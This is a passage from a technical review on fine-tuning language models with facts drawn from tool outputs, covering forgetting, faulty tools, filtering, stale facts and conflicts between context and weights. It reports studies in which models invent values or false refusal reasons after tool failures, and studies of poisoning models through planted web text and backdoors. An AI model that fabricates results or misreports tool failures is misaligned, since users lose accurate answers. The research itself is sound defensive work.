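This is good evidence for interference, at least for this kind of question. Kaplan and colleagues explain it with a simplified model of memory, in which each subject has an internal representation $k$ and each answer has a direction $u$. One training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

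$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer direction under the model's current predictions. The angle brackets are dot products, which are large when two representations point the same way. The first bracket says which answers the step favours, and the second says how much of the change reaches the old subject. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. After enough such steps, "Greece" can overtake "Italy".

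In this model, forgetting grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared similarity to the old subject. That gives the right order for the four rows, but not if the table's similarities are taken at face value. The product is then at least 200,000 for a million random identifiers and at most 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places, yet the identifiers caused less forgetting, possibly because the measured similarity includes features shared by almost any text. The formula helps explain why similar names interfere, but it can't yet predict how much forgetting a given dataset will cause.

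The identifier test also doesn't rule out that the model has learned a habit of answering without grounds. Gekhman and colleagues found that learning unknown facts lowered accuracy even on kinds of question that were absent from training. For example, learning where one place is could make a model worse at naming the founder of something else, which is harder to explain as spillover from the new fact. They took the drop in accuracy as a sign of such a habit.

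In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) add evidence that training a model on claims it doesn't know gives it a habit of answering rather than refusing. They sorted the claims in a set of training answers by whether Qwen 3 4B already knew them, then varied the share of known claims while keeping the number of training examples and refusals the same. The model trained only on known claims refused to write 214 of 500 biographies, compared with 13 when half the claims were known and 4 when none were. Wikipedia supported 51.8% of the claims made by the model trained only on known claims, and about 39% of those made by the other two. But that model also stated fewer correct facts, 2,679 compared with 4,268 for the half-known version.

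These results are compatible because Kaplan's team counted errors on facts the model had known well, while many of the biographies concern people the model barely knew. Interference may explain most of the errors on well-known facts, and habit may explain more of the errors in the biographies.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose another mechanism in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. In their experiments, learning new facts made a model pay less attention to the name in the question and more to the words around it. The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording.

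This is hard to reconcile with the biography study, in which attention patterns stayed stable and a toy model with no attention layers reproduced the forgetting. Dang and colleagues also found that restraining changes in attention reduced the errors, but on some tests it left attention to the name even lower. Attention may contribute to the problem, but the evidence that it is the main cause is mixed.

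### What this means for facts from tools

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct test with retrieved facts. The researchers had Llama-2 7B write biographies with and without a retrieval system, then trained the model on each set and asked it for biographies of other people without retrieval. In the training biographies, 55.4% of claims were correct with retrieval and 39.1% without. But the model trained on the biographies written with retrieval was slightly less accurate, with 35.7% of its claims correct compared with 37.9% for the model trained on its own unaided writing. It stated about as many correct facts per biography, but two more false ones.

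The gap was much larger with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs. Accuracy fell to 23.5% when the retrieval-based text was the better output and the model's own text the worse one, but reached 41.6% when both outputs came from the model and were chosen by a factual accuracy score. So training on accurate tool results can make a model less accurate about subjects the tool results didn't cover. Training on the model's own text does not reliably prevent this, however. Becker and colleagues tested a version of that approach on general instructions and found no improvement over ordinary SFT.

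The FLAME experiment doesn't show whether similar names caused the damage. If interference works as Kaplan's team suggests, facts from company registers and similar databases are risky to train on. A register might return thousands of ferry operators, most with names much like those of companies the model already knows. Learning that Quill heads Tarnholt Ferries could then make the model more likely to give her name when asked about a real ferry company. This is an inference, since none of these experiments stored a tool's outputs in a model's weights and then checked its old facts about similar entities.

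Real tool-use traces offer only indirect evidence. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on four sets of these traces. All four lowered its scores on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, two tests that depend heavily on general knowledge, while most improved its reasoning scores. Facts in the traces could have interfered with what the model already knew, but something else about the training, such as the change in format, could also have caused the drop.

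How a trainer selects traces may matter too. Dang and colleagues found that new facts did the most harm when every training example of a given type was new to the model, for instance when it didn't know any of the university subjects in its training questions. Even a small number of such examples caused many errors. A trainer who keeps only the look-ups for questions the model couldn't have answered alone would create this situation.

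Their remedy is to put some known facts at the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy on old facts was close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and clearly higher than when the same data was in random order. Even 5% helped. For the ferry register, this would mean finishing with questions about companies whose chief executives the model can already name. The scores cover only old facts, so a trainer would also need to check that the model can still recall Quill.

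## When the tool is wrong

Suppose a clerk at the company register types a name into the wrong row, and a query for the head of Tarnholt Ferries returns Edwin Marsh instead of Marta Quill. A model that reads this entry may tell a user that Marsh heads the company. The clerk can fix the problem by correcting the row, unless a developer has already trained a model on the trace.

A model can accept a wrong tool output while answering, and a wrong output can become a training target. Researchers have studied the first failure much more directly than the second. The first often leads to the second, because the model repeats the wrong output in its answer and the training loss includes that answer.

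### Accepting a wrong output

In an early test, *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models 300 short arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7). Each problem came with a calculator result that had a wrong digit, the wrong number of digits or the wrong sign. The models often copied the wrong number and made up reasoning to justify it. Some did far worse than they had without a calculator.

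The researchers then asked the models to verify the tool's output and added a warning to the prompt: "The tool can sometimes give incorrect answers." These are the results when the models reasoned step by step.

| Model | Correct without warning (%) | Correct with warning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Command-R | 29 | 42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 81 |
| Command-R+ | 60 | 84 |
| GPT-4 | 86 | 89 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93 | 95 |

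The warning helped the weaker models most. In a separate test, where models only had to accept or reject the calculator's results, warnings also made the smaller models reject many correct ones.

All five models are now obsolete. Arithmetic is also an easy case because a model can redo a sum to check the tool's result, but it can't work out a name in a register.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested newer models on longer tasks, such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel. Six models worked through 24 tasks in 1,920 trials. In most trials, software around the tools introduced a single fault. Three of the four kinds of fault produced an error message. The fourth returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing.

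| Fault | Model treated the result as a problem (%) |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6 |
| Missing tool | 91.2 |
| Renamed argument | 91.2 |
| Wrong value, no error message | 58.8 |
| No fault | 26.8 |

Another language model made these judgements from each model's output, and its judgements matched a human's on about 86% of a sample. That is accurate enough to trust a gap of 32 points. The last row shows that models also flagged more than a quarter of the correct results, so a flag only roughly doubles the odds that a value is wrong.

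Reasoning models flagged problems 9.3 points less often than ordinary models from the same families. They changed their next action more often but completed no more tasks.

Kraishan also tried asking two of the models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected. Detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kraishan suggests that the warning in *Tools Fail* worked better because the models there had only one output to judge, while Kraishan's had to spot the error in the middle of a task. The wording may also matter, since the earlier warning was that the tool could be wrong.

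Wrong values from a tool had little effect on whether the task succeeded, because they often change only what the model tells the user. In 60.4% of trials with a wrong value, files, bookings and other records ended in the same state as in a run without faults. The baseline was 63.3%, the rate at which two runs without faults matched each other. A trainer who keeps every trace in which the task succeeded would therefore keep many whose answers contain a false statement.

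*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks. Each task runs once without faults and once with each of four kinds of fault, for a total of 2,000 cases. The table shows nine models' average recovery rate when their prompt warned them about tool failures and suggested what to do.

| How long the fault lasts | Recovery after an error message (%) | Recovery after a wrong output with no error message (%) |
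|---|---|---|
| First call only | 81.4 | 27.7 |
| Every call | 38.1 | 17.6 |

Averaged over the two rows, the gap is about 37 points. The warning did help here. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when nothing went wrong, but only 5.75% when one call returned a wrong output. The warning raised that to 27.75%, and it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 6.75% to 43.25%. This prompt also described recovery strategies, so it gave the models more guidance than Kraishan's one-line request.

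Models released since then may do better, but increasing size alone probably won't fix this quickly. Among the six open-weight models in the test, task success rose by about 18 points with a tenfold increase in size, but recovery rose by only 5.

### Why an error message helps so much

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied how a model responds to the user when a tool returns nothing usable. They wrote 1,024 questions about data in fictional internal systems, such as a bank account's balance or a product's stock. The model had to call the tool, which always failed in one of eight ways.

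The main analysis covers the 688 questions that the tool could answer, according to its description. The researchers called a response dishonest if it stated a value that the tool's reply didn't support, or if it declined to answer for an invented reason, such as a lack of permission. The results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to base its answer on the returned value.

| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest responses (%) |
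|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error | 0.0 |
| Timeout | Error | 0.0 |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | OK | 45.3 |
| Corrupted value, such as "#Zx!!" | OK | 23.3 |
| Out-of-date or unavailable value | OK | 18.6 |
| Required field missing | OK | 14.0 |
| Empty result | OK | 8.1 |
| Reply cut off before the value | OK | 3.5 |

When a tool call returns an explicit error message, the model only has to report the failure. When the status is "OK" and the value is "[REDACTED]", the model has to infer that the call failed, even though the status suggests it succeeded. The results were worst when something else filled the answer's place, and much better when the reply was visibly incomplete.

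The overall rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87% when the prompt told the model to write a status line, either OK or FAILED, before its answer and listed what counts as a failure. Weaker instructions to verify the output left the rate between 4.5% and 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues attribute the difference to giving the model an explicit alternative to answering. But every question in the test had an unusable tool reply, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. A developer would need to check how often the status line makes a model reject good replies.

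The false entry for Tarnholt Ferries is harder to detect than any of these cases. As a next step, Sethi and colleagues propose a short program that recognises "[REDACTED]" or an empty field and turns it into an explicit error before the model sees it. That program would pass "Edwin Marsh" because the name looks exactly like a correct entry. To detect the error, a model needs other information, such as a news story that names Quill.

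Trainers can search the logs for explicit errors and remove them from the training data. Failures that produce no explicit error, which models handle worst while answering, are therefore the most likely to reach the training set.

### Training on injected faults

Developers usually train on traces in which the tools worked. For *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) inserted faults into tasks from an existing tool-use dataset and had GPT-5 write the steps that would recover from each one. The result was more than 50,000 traces, about 80% of which contained a failure. The training loss gives extra weight to the recovery steps.

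With PALADIN, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model recovered from 89.86% of failures (the results table gives 89.68%), up from 23.75%. Training accounts for only part of this gain, because when a fault occurs, PALADIN also looks up the most similar of more than 55 example failures and follows that example's recovery plan. Without this look-up, the trained model recovered from 61.4% of failures. GPT-5 simulated the tools and graded the results, so recovery with real services could differ.

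Most of the faults the paper lists are explicit, such as timeouts, rejected passwords and badly formatted replies. The same approach would probably work for faults that produce no error message but leave a clue, such as a negative stock count or two tools that disagree. It can't work when a tool returns a name swapped at random. If a tool in the training traces returned "Marsh" instead of "Quill" and the model then objected, nothing in the context would explain the objection. The model could only learn to object to a certain share of names, whether or not they were right.

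*Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini to correct false information in its first reasoning step. Afterwards the model always offered a correction, but even in the best setup only about 80% of the corrections were factual. Accuracy on questions without false information also fell slightly.

Traces with injected faults need careful masking as well. If the model first repeats the false name "Edwin Marsh" and then corrects itself, the trainer should leave the first statement out of the loss. Otherwise the recovery data will also train the model on false statements.

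### How a false name gets into the weights

Suppose the model queries the register, retrieves the false entry and outputs "Edwin Marsh heads Tarnholt Ferries." Closed-book SFT on this answer raises the probability of "Marsh" just as it would have raised that of the correct name, "Quill", because the gradient doesn't depend on whether the target is true. Self-distillation has the same weakness, since a teacher with the false entry in its context trains the student to produce the false name.

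Some methods assume this problem away. R1-Searcher++, for example, treats retrieved text as entirely correct. Other trainers filter their traces first. If a share $e$ of the traces is false, and a filter removes a share $r$ of the false ones and $k$ of the true ones, the false share afterwards is

$$\frac{e(1-r)}{e(1-r) + (1-e)(1-k)}.$$

If 5% of 10,000 traces are false, a filter that removes 80% of the false traces and 10% of the true ones leaves 100 false traces among 8,650, or 1.2%. The table compares this filter with others.

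| Filter | False traces left | True traces left | False share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 9,500 | 5.0 |
| Removes 80% of false and 10% of true traces | 100 | 8,550 | 1.2 |
| Removes traces in which the model questioned the result | 206 | 6,954 | 2.9 |
| Asks the same register again | 500 | 9,500 | 5.0 |

The third row uses Kraishan's rates for wrong values and for results without a fault. Those rates come from a different kind of task, so the row is only a rough guide. In this row, removing traces in which the model flags a problem discards more than a quarter of the true traces and still leaves twice as many false ones as the filter in the row above.

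The last row applies only if the register gives the same wrong name every time. A second query would catch a temporary fault, but it would return a clerk's mistake again. Keeping only the traces whose answers match the tool's output can even do harm. If the model ignored the false entry and correctly named Quill from memory, this filter would delete one of the few traces with the right name.

A false share of 1.2% is an average over all companies. The 100 remaining false traces could cover 100 companies once each or one company 100 times. If every trace about Tarnholt Ferries came from the register while the entry was wrong, all of the training data about the company's chief executive is false. A filter that accepts Marsh in one trace will probably accept him in the rest, since they all contain the same plausible entry.

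The 5% is an assumption, and real training data can be much worse. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) reports a check of 40 answers from a training set written by Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early and fairly weak model. Eleven (27.5%) contained a clearly false claim, and the count rose to 16 when less certain errors were included. These answers came from a model's memory rather than from a tool, and another language model did the checking, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a well-kept register is wrong. They do show how many errors training data can contain when nobody checks it before training.

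Testing may not reveal the problem either if the answer key comes from the same register. A model that has memorised all 10,000 unfiltered traces would score 100%, although 5% of its answers are false. A model that had somehow learned Quill's name would lose a point for giving it. The simulator-scored tests in Adapting While Learning have this limitation.

To find the errors, someone has to compare a random sample of traces with a different source. If 1.2% of traces are false, a sample of 50 will contain no false ones more than half the time. A sample needs about 260 traces to have a 95% chance of including at least one false one.

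### How many false answers it takes

Several experiments vary the share of false answers in the training data, but none of them uses tool traces. The definition of "share" also differs between them.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, varied how often each fact appeared in a false version in the training data. They wrote false versions of 52 well-known facts, such as "the capital of France is Marseille". They then continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on many rewordings of the true and false versions.

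| Share of statements that were false (%) | Answers that gave the false version (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5–9 |
| 50 | 27–33 |
| 90–100 | More than 55, up to about 64 |

Whatever the mix of true and false statements, usually between a quarter and a third of the answers matched neither version. The models kept most of their true answers when true statements outnumbered false ones nine to one. But when a register entry is false, the training data has no true statements to counter it unless the trainer adds some, so Tarnholt Ferries belongs in the bottom row.

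In this experiment, the models shifted most towards the false version on concrete, common facts and were more stable on specialised ones. They had already been trained on all these facts, though, so the experiment can't show what happens with an entirely new name.

Other researchers tested whether a model picks up a general habit of answering wrongly by varying the share of wrong answers across a dataset and then asking new questions. Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, trained small models on about 11,000 instructions and replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the answers with ones that contradicted the facts or the request. When the share of wrong answers was high, average accuracy on 2,018 separate questions settled at about 25%. Grammar stayed essentially perfect, so the style of the answers would not have warned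 a user.

The smallest share in that study is twenty times the 1.2% in the filter example. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) tested a lower share on GPT-4o and reports a sharp drop in both accuracy and safety when only 10% of the fine-tuning data was wrong. No result here covers shares near 1%. The paper concludes that it may be safest not to fine-tune unless the data is reliably good. That seems too strong for tool traces in general, because the wrong data in such experiments differs from occasional mistakes in a database.

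*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) gives one reason why the kind of error matters. It fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers of varying severity and measured how strongly the original model favoured the right ones. The more the training answers contradicted what the model already favoured, the more other problems it developed, including dishonesty and overconfidence. The fine-tuned model gave wrong answers to new questions but could still pick out the right ones in a multiple-choice test.

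By that logic, training on a false name for an obscure ferry company should do little damage to a model's general behaviour, because the model hasn't already learned a different name. A tool that keeps returning false values for well-known facts could do more damage. The multiple-choice result also means that a trainer should test a model by having it write answers, since it may still select the correct answer from a list when it no longer writes that answer itself.

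Tool errors also tend to follow a pattern, while many experiments with wrong labels scatter them at random. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares random and patterned errors in a small model that sorts messages by topic. Changing 20% of the training labels to random topics lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while changing the same share to the topic most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. This is a single run on a classification task, but the direction makes sense because random errors pull the model in different directions and partly cancel out, whereas the model learns a consistent rule from a register that always confuses a parent company with its subsidiary.

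### False and planted web pages

A search engine is a riskier tool than a company register, because anyone can publish a web page for it to find. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) studied what a model learns from false posts that people had actually published. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires.

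The researchers continued training a Qwen3.5 model on text in which these false posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. They trained other versions on corrected posts or neutral text instead, then asked each version for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. The model trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Most of the questions hadn't mentioned arson. Across three runs, the count ranged from 2 to 8 answers out of 12, while the controls never exceeded 1 out of 12.

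That share is close to the 1.2% in the filter example, but all of it concerned a single story. Some of the model's answers left out the number 183 but still included the claim about arrests, so searching only for the number would have missed them.

In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught eight models false capitals, such as Berlin for France, using 1,000 statements per country. When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital in 95.8–100% of cases. The researchers also had a fixed program choose each capital from eight cards, using only a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. With these models, the program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements, although its overall accuracy was 3.3 to 26.4 points lower.

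Conversely, with half as many false statements, some facts passed the direct test but still led the program to the false capital. Asking "Who heads Tarnholt Ferries?" is therefore a useful test for a stored falsehood, but it doesn't show how the model will use the name in other tasks.

People can also plant text for AI systems to find. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes adding about 13 words to search results read by systems that write research reports. With one system, Co-STORM, the search returned the altered page in 60.6% of cases, and the final report mentioned the planted content in 30.7%, or about half the cases where the search had found it. Another system, OmniThink, was more resistant because it selects only the passages most relevant to its topic. This filters out off-topic planted text, but probably not a false name in an article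 about ferries.

If a trainer saves these runs as traces, the planted words appear first in a tool output that is masked from the loss, and then often in a report that is included in it.

Planted text faces more obstacles getting into ordinary pretraining data than into tool-call traces. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) points out that someone who runs a data-poisoning tool controls only what their own site serves. The company building the dataset decides which pages to collect, how to extract the text, and what to filter out or remove as a duplicate. A live search can skip all of these steps and put a new page straight into a trace, so a trainer who wants the same protection has to apply similar filters to the tool outputs.

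*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model, regardless of the size of the model or the dataset. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears when the prompt contains a particular trigger. A false fact, by contrast, has to appear in answers to ordinary questions and may have to compete with true statements, so we can't infer from this finding how many pages it would take to make a model name the wrong chief executive. But the finding is a good reason not to assume that a large dataset makes a small number of planted pages harmless.

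### Checking facts before training

The most effective check is a second, independent source. Suppose two registers are each wrong about 5% of companies, their errors are unrelated, and the trainer keeps only the facts on which they agree. Both registers are right for about 90% of companies and both are wrong for 0.25%, so even if they always gave the same wrong name when both were wrong, less than 0.3% of the kept facts would be false. The trainer would discard about a tenth of the facts.

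That result depends on the sources being independent. If half of each register's errors come from the same faulty filing, the two agree on a false name for 2.5% of companies, and about 2.6% of the names they agree on are false. Web pages often copy from each other, so ten pages that name Edwin Marsh may all repeat one mistake. A trainer should count original sources rather than pages, though this is much harder.

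True statements from a second source can help even when they don't establish which name is right. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, false answers were much rarer when most of the statements about a fact were true. Adding correct traces about other companies wouldn't have this effect for Tarnholt Ferries.

Agreement between several attempts by the same model is a weaker check. It catches misreadings and temporary faults, but not a wrong entry in the register, because ten attempts that all query the register will probably all name Marsh. Comparing the tool's output with what the model already knows works for arithmetic and familiar facts, but it would reject nearly every fact that is new to the model, and those are the facts the trainer wants to store.

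A trainer can also record which tool supplied the fact in each training example, in reply to which query, and when. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes one use of such records in a system that stores past conversations and retrieves them later. The researchers added 360 false memories, about 1.2% of the total, and marked them as coming from an untrusted channel so that the search could rank them lower. The label doesn't identify falsehoods, since true messages from the same channel would get it too. And the error in the company register would get a good rating, because the register is normally a trusted source.

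Provenance records, which show which tool results each trace used, are more useful once someone has found a mistake. If some of the tool's data turns out to have been wrong for a week, a trainer with good records can find every trace that used it, including those where the error appears only in the model's own words. Deleting those traces protects the next training run, but it doesn't correct a model that has already trained on them.

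## When the stored fact is out of date

Suppose a developer trains a model in April on the register's entry of 14 March 2026, which correctly names Marta Quill as head of Tarnholt Ferries. In May, Oskar Lind replaces her, but the model still names Quill. Unlike a tool output that was wrong from the start, the entry would have passed every check, including a comparison with a second register, because it was true when the developer checked it.

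The weights usually store the name but not the date or the source, unless the trainer writes these into the answer. A dated statement such as "Marta Quill headed Tarnholt Ferries on 14 March 2026" stays true, but the model still has to infer whether Quill holds the post when someone asks.

### How fast stored facts go stale

If a share $r$ of the facts changes each year, and every fact is equally likely to change, the share that is stale after $t$ years is

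$$s(t) = 1 - (1-r)^t.$$

With $r$ = 10%, the share of stale facts is 10% after one year, 19% after two and 41% after five. The second year adds 9 points rather than 10 because some changes affect facts that were already stale.

Real facts change at different rates. A birthplace never changes, while a share price changes by the minute. If half the facts never change and the other half change at 20% a year, 10% of all the facts are still stale after one year. After two years, 18% are stale overall, but 36% of the changeable half is wrong. A trainer should therefore estimate $r$ separately for each kind of fact, and could have the model look up the fastest-changing kinds with the tool.

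Retraining resets the clock, but only if the trainer runs the queries again. Retraining on saved traces just teaches the model the old names a second time. If a new version comes out every $T$ years, and $d$ is the delay between the queries and the release, the average stale share while a version is in use is

$$\bar{s} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\int_{d}^{d+T} (1-r)^t\,dt.$$

With $r$ = 10%, this gives:

| Time between versions | Average stale, no delay (%) | Stale at the end, no delay (%) | Average stale, six-month delay (%) | Stale at the end, six-month delay (%) |
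|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 9.8 | 19.0 | 14.5 | 23.2 |
| 1 year | 5.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 14.6 |
| 6 months | 2.6 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 10.0 |

Without a delay before release, retraining twice as often roughly halves the average share of stale facts. With a six-month delay, 5.1% of the facts are already stale on the day of release, and more frequent retraining can't bring the average below that.

At the same rate of change, an index refreshed every night never has more than about 0.03% of its facts out of date. Each correction also takes little work. *KARLA* (2026) compares the two kinds of update using altered facts from YAGO, a public database. Putting the altered facts into a model's weights took hundreds of training steps, even with training data written for that purpose. Larger models needed fewer steps. Replacing the database that a model consulted took no training, but the model sometimes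 still gave the value it had memorised instead of the new one.

### Stale pages in the index

An index has this advantage only while someone maintains it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which had for four decades required judges to defer to federal agencies. With one outdated document added to the prompt, Llama gave wrong answers to 30% of the questions it had answered correctly on its own, and Qwen to 37%. An instruction to follow the document raised these rates to 66% and 75%. When the document was current, models followed it in 97–100% of trials.

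For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document fixed and changed only the question's stated date, so that the document was valid in one version and superseded in the other. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B answered correctly on both dates in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50 cases, depending on whether this information appeared in a sentence or a table. Smaller models improved less.

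This is a problem for the idea of storing a date with each fact. The useful date is when Quill's term ended, which nobody knew in March. Adding that date to the weights later takes another round of training.

Systems that keep every version of a fact can also answer with an old one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models on an agent's stored notes, and the prompt always included the note with the latest value. Accuracy fell when an unrelated note in the prompt was replaced with one containing the superseded value, and each time this turned a right answer wrong, the model had picked the old value. The old values in this test often matched common knowledge, so the models' weights may have favoured them too. The paper recommends retiring superseded notes or marking them as inactive.

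### Old and new names in the same weights

Training a model on Lind's name doesn't necessarily erase Quill's. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 8,746 changes of office-holder, in posts including chief executive, head of state and football coach. When asked who holds the post, the models gave the earlier holder a higher probability than the later one in 53–54% of cases.

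That figure includes changes the models may never have learned about. The researchers therefore looked at the records where a dated question made the later name reasonably probable. In 4% to 10% of these, depending on the model, the later name was the more probable one only when the question included a date. Heads of state had the highest rate of such conflicts, followed by chief executives.

Putting a date in front of the plain question brought out the later name in 61–81% of the conflicts. Some of that success was to be expected, because Hossain and colleagues had used dated questions to find the conflicts. They also copied part of the model's internal state from the dated question into its processing of the undated one, and this alone switched the answer in 72–85% of cases. So the later name was in the weights, but the plain question didn't bring it out. For a developer who has retrained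 a model on new register entries, adding today's date to the prompt is easy to try, though it can't help if the model has never seen Lind's name.

### A gate between the weights and the context

When the model does query the register, the reply names Lind while the weights favour Quill. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, describe this situation with two predictors and a gate:

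$$f(\tilde{x}) = \alpha(\tilde{x})\, g(x) + \big(1 - \alpha(\tilde{x})\big)\, h(\tilde{x}).$$

Here $x$ is the question and $\tilde{x}$ is the question with its context. The in-weight predictor $g$ uses only the question, so it must have memorised the answer. The in-context predictor $h$ copies answers from the context. The gate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and can differ for every input. If $g$ assigns probability 1 to Quill, $h$ assigns probability 1 to Lind and $\alpha$ is 0.9, the model names Quill with probability 0.9.

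Training sets the gate according to which predictor has done better. Looking back over the training data, the best choice for a given input is

$$\alpha^*(\tilde{x}) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \sum_{t:\,\tilde{x}_t = \tilde{x}} \big[\ell_t(g) - \ell_t(h)\big] < 0,$$

and 0 otherwise, where $\ell_t$ is the loss on training example $t$. Early in training $h$ usually wins, because $g$ hasn't memorised anything yet. But with $N_x$ examples of a question and $C$ possible answers, the gap between a good in-weight predictor's loss and the lowest possible loss shrinks roughly as

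$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log N_x}{N_x}.$$

For ten possible answers, this comes to about 1.04 after 10 examples, 0.21 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000. The in-context predictor's loss has a floor that depends on how much irrelevant material the context contains. If the answer is nearly always the same, the in-weight predictor's loss eventually falls below that floor, and the gate shifts towards the in-weight predictor. The comparison covers only the training data, so it doesn't account for facts that change afterwards.

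Chan and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial data and on images of handwritten characters. In many runs the models first used the context and then stopped, sooner for common classes than for rare ones. But when the inputs were very noisy, memorising worked poorly and the models kept using the context. When the context always contained the answer, the models could solve the task by using the context or by memorising. In those runs, their use of context lasted throughout training on the artificial data, and weakened but did not disappear on the handwritten characters.

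Open-book training on traces resembles the case where the context always contains the answer, so it does little to discourage copying. In closed-book training, only the in-weight predictor can reduce the loss. The gate could learn to favour the weights only when there is no reply to read. But Chan and colleagues point out that if the gate varies smoothly, inputs on which the weights do better will also shift it towards the weights on similar inputs. The Tarnholt question with and without the register's reply would be one such pair. Closed-book training might therefore make a model more likely to ignore a fresh reply, although their theory covers a much simpler system than a language model.

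They also ran a small test on a real language model, the 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini Nano 1. They fine-tuned it on eight closed-book questions about where someone lives, such as "Where does Kaitlyn live?", with the answer Kingston. Then they put a contradicting sentence before each question, saying that the person lived in Kjheergg, an invented city. The original model answered Kjheergg all eight times. The fine-tuned model answered Kjheergg four times, the memorised city twice, and a different name twice. When the sentence named Toronto instead, the model almost always answered Toronto. The test shows that memorising a fact can make a model less likely to use a newer one in its prompt, but eight questions are too few to estimate how often this happens.

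Open-book training can have a similar effect if the model already knows the answers. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites experiments by Goyal and colleagues in which fine-tuning on such examples made models rely more on their weights and less on the context. Training on examples whose context contradicts the model's stored knowledge moved them back toward the context. A trainer who stores register entries could mix in traces where the register returns a different name from the stored one and the correct response uses the register's name.

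### Which side wins

In the newest measurements, models mostly follow the context over their stored facts, at least when the prompt is short and contains a single clear statement. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions and placed a false statement before each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the statement 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Developers want this behaviour when the stored fact is out of date, though it is a weakness when the tool is wrong.

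The models followed the false statement less often in another version, where the conversation already contained the model's own answer and then a remark that a new source disagreed. In that version, Claude followed the false statement 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. All five models also followed false statements less often when the subject was well known. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rate fell from 84.6% for the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects to 53.8% for the most-viewed. The effect of an earlier answer matters for traces because a model may write "Marta Quill heads Tarnholt Ferries, but I should check" before it calls the register, so it has already given an answer when the reply arrives.

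Jeripity Venkata also uses this distinction to explain why older studies disagreed. One found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while another found that they accepted the new answer about 96% of the time. The first study replaced a single name in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage still fitted the original answer. The second used fluent passages written to support the new answer. A bare register entry contains no other details that would contradict or support the new answer.

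Results for smaller open models are less consistent. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 of them, with up to 32 billion parameters, using prompts like "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Overall, the models gave the memorised answer rather than the one in the prompt 24% of the time. They did so 58% of the time for official languages but only 7% for company founders and headquarters. The figure for companies is low partly because many of the small models didn't know the founders. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often.

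Changing only the form of the question, for instance to one that begins "Of course, the capital of", moved a model's reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points. Further training after pretraining had no consistent effect. It reduced reliance on memory by 12.7 points on average in the Qwen3 models and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. A developer who wants to know how a model treats fresh register entries will have to test it with the prompts it will be used with.

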